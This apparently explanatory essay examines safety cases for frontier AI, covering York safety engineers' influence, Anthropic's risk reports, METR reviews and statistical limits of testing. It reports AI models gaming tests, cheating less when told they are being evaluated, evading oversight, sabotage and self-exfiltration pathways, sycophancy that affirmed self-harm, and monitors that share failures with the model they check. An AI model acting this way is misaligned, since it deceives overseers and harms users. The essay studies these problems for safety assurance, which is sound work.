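The report still supports defence in depth, stating that layers of safeguards can protect much better than any single one. In a separate passage on society's reliance on a few models, it says that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. The report does not apply this point to safeguards, but the point supports the warning from McDermid and his colleagues about using one language model to check another.

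### What the citations reveal

Some of the work cited in these passages comes from York. The interim report's discussion of safety cases cites a 2004 paper by Tim Kelly, a longtime York colleague of McDermid's and one of the main developers of Goal Structuring Notation. Its passage on governance cites a 2010 paper on car safety by Robert Palin and Ibrahim Habli, McDermid's frequent co-author. The January 2025 report adds AMLAS, York's method for assuring machine learning. Its new definition of a safety case closely follows Kelly's.

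The most direct link to McDermid's work is in the Second Key Update, which cites *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, a paper he co-wrote. The entry on safety cases in the February 2026 report cites no work from York. It relies on three papers about frontier AI and on Google DeepMind's safety framework.

One would expect this pattern if McDermid had recommended reading to the writers, but they had other ways to find the same material. Kelly's work is a standard reference that anyone looking up safety cases would find. The interim report also cites Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett's 2023 review of risk assessment techniques that AI companies could take from other industries. Hoda Heidari, a writer on the January 2025 report, had co-written a paper that the report cites for an approach inspired by safety engineering. Shalaleh Rismani, a writer on the Second Key Update and the 2026 report,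 had published on applying safety engineering to machine learning.

The UK AI Security Institute is another plausible route. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote four of the eight works that the Second Key Update cites when it introduces safety cases, and the January 2025 report thanks him for his help. The institute also houses part of the report's secretariat.

The January 2025 revisions are slightly better evidence of a safety engineer's involvement than the citations are, because someone noticed that the account of "safety of the intended function" was incomplete and improved it. McDermid could have done that, but so could any reader who looked up the standard. He probably did not draft the original wording of that part of the interim report himself, because a specialist in software safety would be unlikely to illustrate safety by design with a limit on the length of conversations.

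## Can a safety case be made for general-purpose AI?

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the suitability of safety cases for general-purpose AI as contested. Supporters' first argument is that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. A gap in the developer's argument then counts against releasing the model, so people who doubt the model's safety don't have to find the dangerous behaviour themselves.

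They also want a single argument that combines a frontier model's scattered test scores and red-teaming results. Writing that argument down also exposes its assumptions. "Our testers could not get the model to do it" only supports "the model cannot do it" if the testers tried hard enough, and a safety case has to argue that they did.

Joshua Clymer and three co-authors set out an early version of the safety case for frontier AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They described four arguments a developer might make: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. They expected that developers would no longer be able to make the first argument as models improved. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later built safety case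 templates on this work.

### What one developer has argued

Anthropic has published some of the fullest attempts, which it calls risk reports and which have the parts of a safety case. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that its model Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It did not think these general points were enough, so it also analysed the most likely routes to sabotage one by one.

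Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around oversight without being caught. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because seeing no misconduct is good evidence that there is little of it only if the models can't hide it.

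Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence for its claim that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed: its record with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

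*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists on ai.rud.is, reports that the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". This is mildly encouraging about the method, because a company writing only to reassure would be unlikely to report a worse rating.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who all work with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, checked parts of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted its text, but did neither.

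METR had much more access for its review of the section on AI that automates AI research, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can see exactly where METR and Anthropic differ, which is much of what supporters want from a written argument.

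### The objection from York

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who want to keep safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper for the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, argues that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. All three authors work at the University of York, Morgan in its law school. McDermid is not an author, so the paper is not evidence of his opinion.

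Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that Clymer and colleagues start the safety case too late. Safety engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design, and keep revising it until the system is retired. Clymer and colleagues wrote theirs for the decision to deploy, although they said developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Feakins and colleagues think a case that starts so late can show little more than that the developer looked for problems and found none. They contrast this with aerospace, where a system is fit to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing what happens when a bird hits it is one check among many.

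Researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. If they drop the practices those industries rely on, they can't cite those industries' track record as support. This argument seems right, although Habli and McDermid have acknowledged elsewhere that the track record is less well established than one might hope.

Several of the other objections concern craft:

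- In an AISI template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough.
- Clymer and colleagues suggested turning safety arguments into hard standards. The York authors reply that a safety case is useful because it can change with the system and its setting.
- Clymer and colleagues also proposed reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case, an idea the International AI Safety Report took up. According to the York authors, Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them, and their inventor meant them to replace safety cases.

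They also disagree with Hilton and colleagues, whose 2025 paper on safety cases implies that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. The York authors think these arguments are needed more as capability grows, because more depends on the people running a model when it is powerful and opaque.

Their alternative starts from hazards, as McDermid's method does, and has developers track them in a log. One of their examples is a model that might help someone make a weapon. The relevant information is in the training data, which is too large to clean completely. So the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse, then teaches it to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and the feedback training may also make the model more inclined to flatter its users. A named "risk owner" has to decide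 whether to accept the remaining risk or put more resources into reducing it.

They then draw a case in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context. Two hazardous events sit below it: the model deceives its overseers about its aims, or it gives out dangerous material on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each branch has controls for development, deployment and post-deployment, such as filtered training data, restricted access and monitoring.

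The diagram is a clear improvement on a collection of test results, but its percentages are placeholders. For instance, it gives the fall in harmful output from filtering the data as "X%". Somebody still has to find X and explain why it is large enough. One control against deception is oversight by another model, which raises the problem of shared failures McDermid and his colleagues warned about. The York authors have shown what a through-life case would look like, but they have not shown that anyone can complete one.

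Recent events support their argument about timing. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI wrote that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Anthropic already addresses some of these risks, with claims about how it trained its models and about harm from using them inside the company.

### Open-ended hazards and missing limits

A developer can't list every hazard of a model that people can use for almost anything. The usual response is to list catastrophes instead of uses. Clymer and colleagues defined catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's computers. It separately claims that this list is sufficient.

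Narrowing the claim makes the work feasible, but it also excludes many harms. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests missed that its model GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses the episode to show how evaluations can underestimate risk. A safety case that covered only the risk of thousands of deaths would not have addressed this failure, even if the case was sound. A hazard log that staff update throughout a model's life would help with later incidents of this kind, but probably less with the first.

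The next question is how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic answers with words such as "low", and no outside body has decided whether that level is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues point to the British principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, under which a company may stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone other than the company must still judge what is disproportionate. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established standards that guide such judgements elsewhere.

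In the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a meeting in May 2026, Casper and Mindermann suggest that sharing carefully defined risk thresholds, even with competitors, may be in the interest of companies and governments. They also observe that some companies have revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds or new rules took effect. Such revisions may well be improvements, but a limit offers less protection if the developer can change it. AISI hopes that the best practice it develops with companies could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to make requirements mandatory.

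### Why failure rates are so hard to estimate

If a developer runs *n* independent tests and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day would fail 10,000 times daily. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

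Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers deliberately search for unusual inputs. Casper and Mindermann report that participants in one large competition found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. They add that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst a model can do.

The reply is that engineers also accept qualitative arguments. Anthropic, for example, argues that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to do serious harm and that the company's monitoring would catch at least one. Repeated attempts can make detection likely. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of detection, the company would catch at least one of 20 attempts about 88% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a model that has found a blind spot in the monitoring can use it every time. Some harms also need only one successful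 attempt, which is presumably why Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately.

### Paper safety

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, which killed fourteen people, is the standard warning about safety cases that become paperwork. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They used the case to document that belief, and missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The company acting as independent adviser endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" partly to make people look for dangers instead of confirming safety.

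AI developers face the same temptation, and their commercial launches depend on the outcome. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases done badly. Their reply is correct but somewhat understates how hard it is to do a safety case well, since the Nimrod team also had a recognised method and applied it badly.

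Independent review helps only if the reviewers have enough time and access to disagree. METR's deeper review of Anthropic's report meets this condition better than its lightweight review. Anthropic also includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. This may catch errors, but it can hardly count as independent because Claude is the family of models being assessed.

### When the model recognises the test

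The most awkward difficulty is that a model may behave well because it detects signs that it is being tested. This problem did not arise with the Nimrod aircraft, which flew the same way whether or not inspectors were aboard.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

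A safety case that uses these results needs an extra argument to show that the model would have behaved the same way had it not suspected a test. The figure does not mean that 96% of the results are worthless, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and could believe it without behaving differently.

Anthropic's measurements suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested does sometimes affect its behaviour. In 43% of the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, its reading of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far the awareness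 changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

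The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But a developer who reported the 7% would have understated the rate without the warning, 34%, by a factor of nearly five. Even the 34% may be inaccurate, because the model could have guessed that it was in a test.

Casper and Mindermann suggest removing the cues that let models detect tests, making tests harder to game and watching for suspicious behaviour during testing. These steps should help for a time, but they will need to improve as models get better at detecting tests. Developers could also run the same test with and without a warning, as peralice did, and publish the difference.

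A safety case is stronger if it relies less on the model's good behaviour. Separate software keeps McDermid's drone out of a no-fly zone, and tests of that software remain valid even if the language model can detect that it is being tested. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject has few boundaries that separate software could enforce, so more of its safety case has to rest on tests of the model.

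### The organisation around the model

Part of the case can rest on the developer instead. In the system safety section of the Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann point out that the risk from a worrying test result depends largely on what the company does next. Staff might raise the alarm quickly, or managers might play the result down because they have other priorities. A system safety assessment covers those processes and incentives as well as the technology, including whether a critical system would keep working as intended if someone made a mistake, an insider turned hostile or a component failed.

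They want safety cases to cover a system's full life cycle, all its safeguards together, and how the parts interact with each other and the outside world. The York paper on safety cases that McDermid co-wrote asks for something close to this, and the Consensus cites both it and Clymer and colleagues. But the Consensus is a research agenda and does not explain how to carry out such an assessment. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that audits of whole systems and organisations are still uncommon in AI.

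Anthropic's August report gives a good example of what they might find. According to ai.rud.is, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Testing the model alone would probably not have revealed it, because the fault was in the safeguards around the model and in the company's checks on them.
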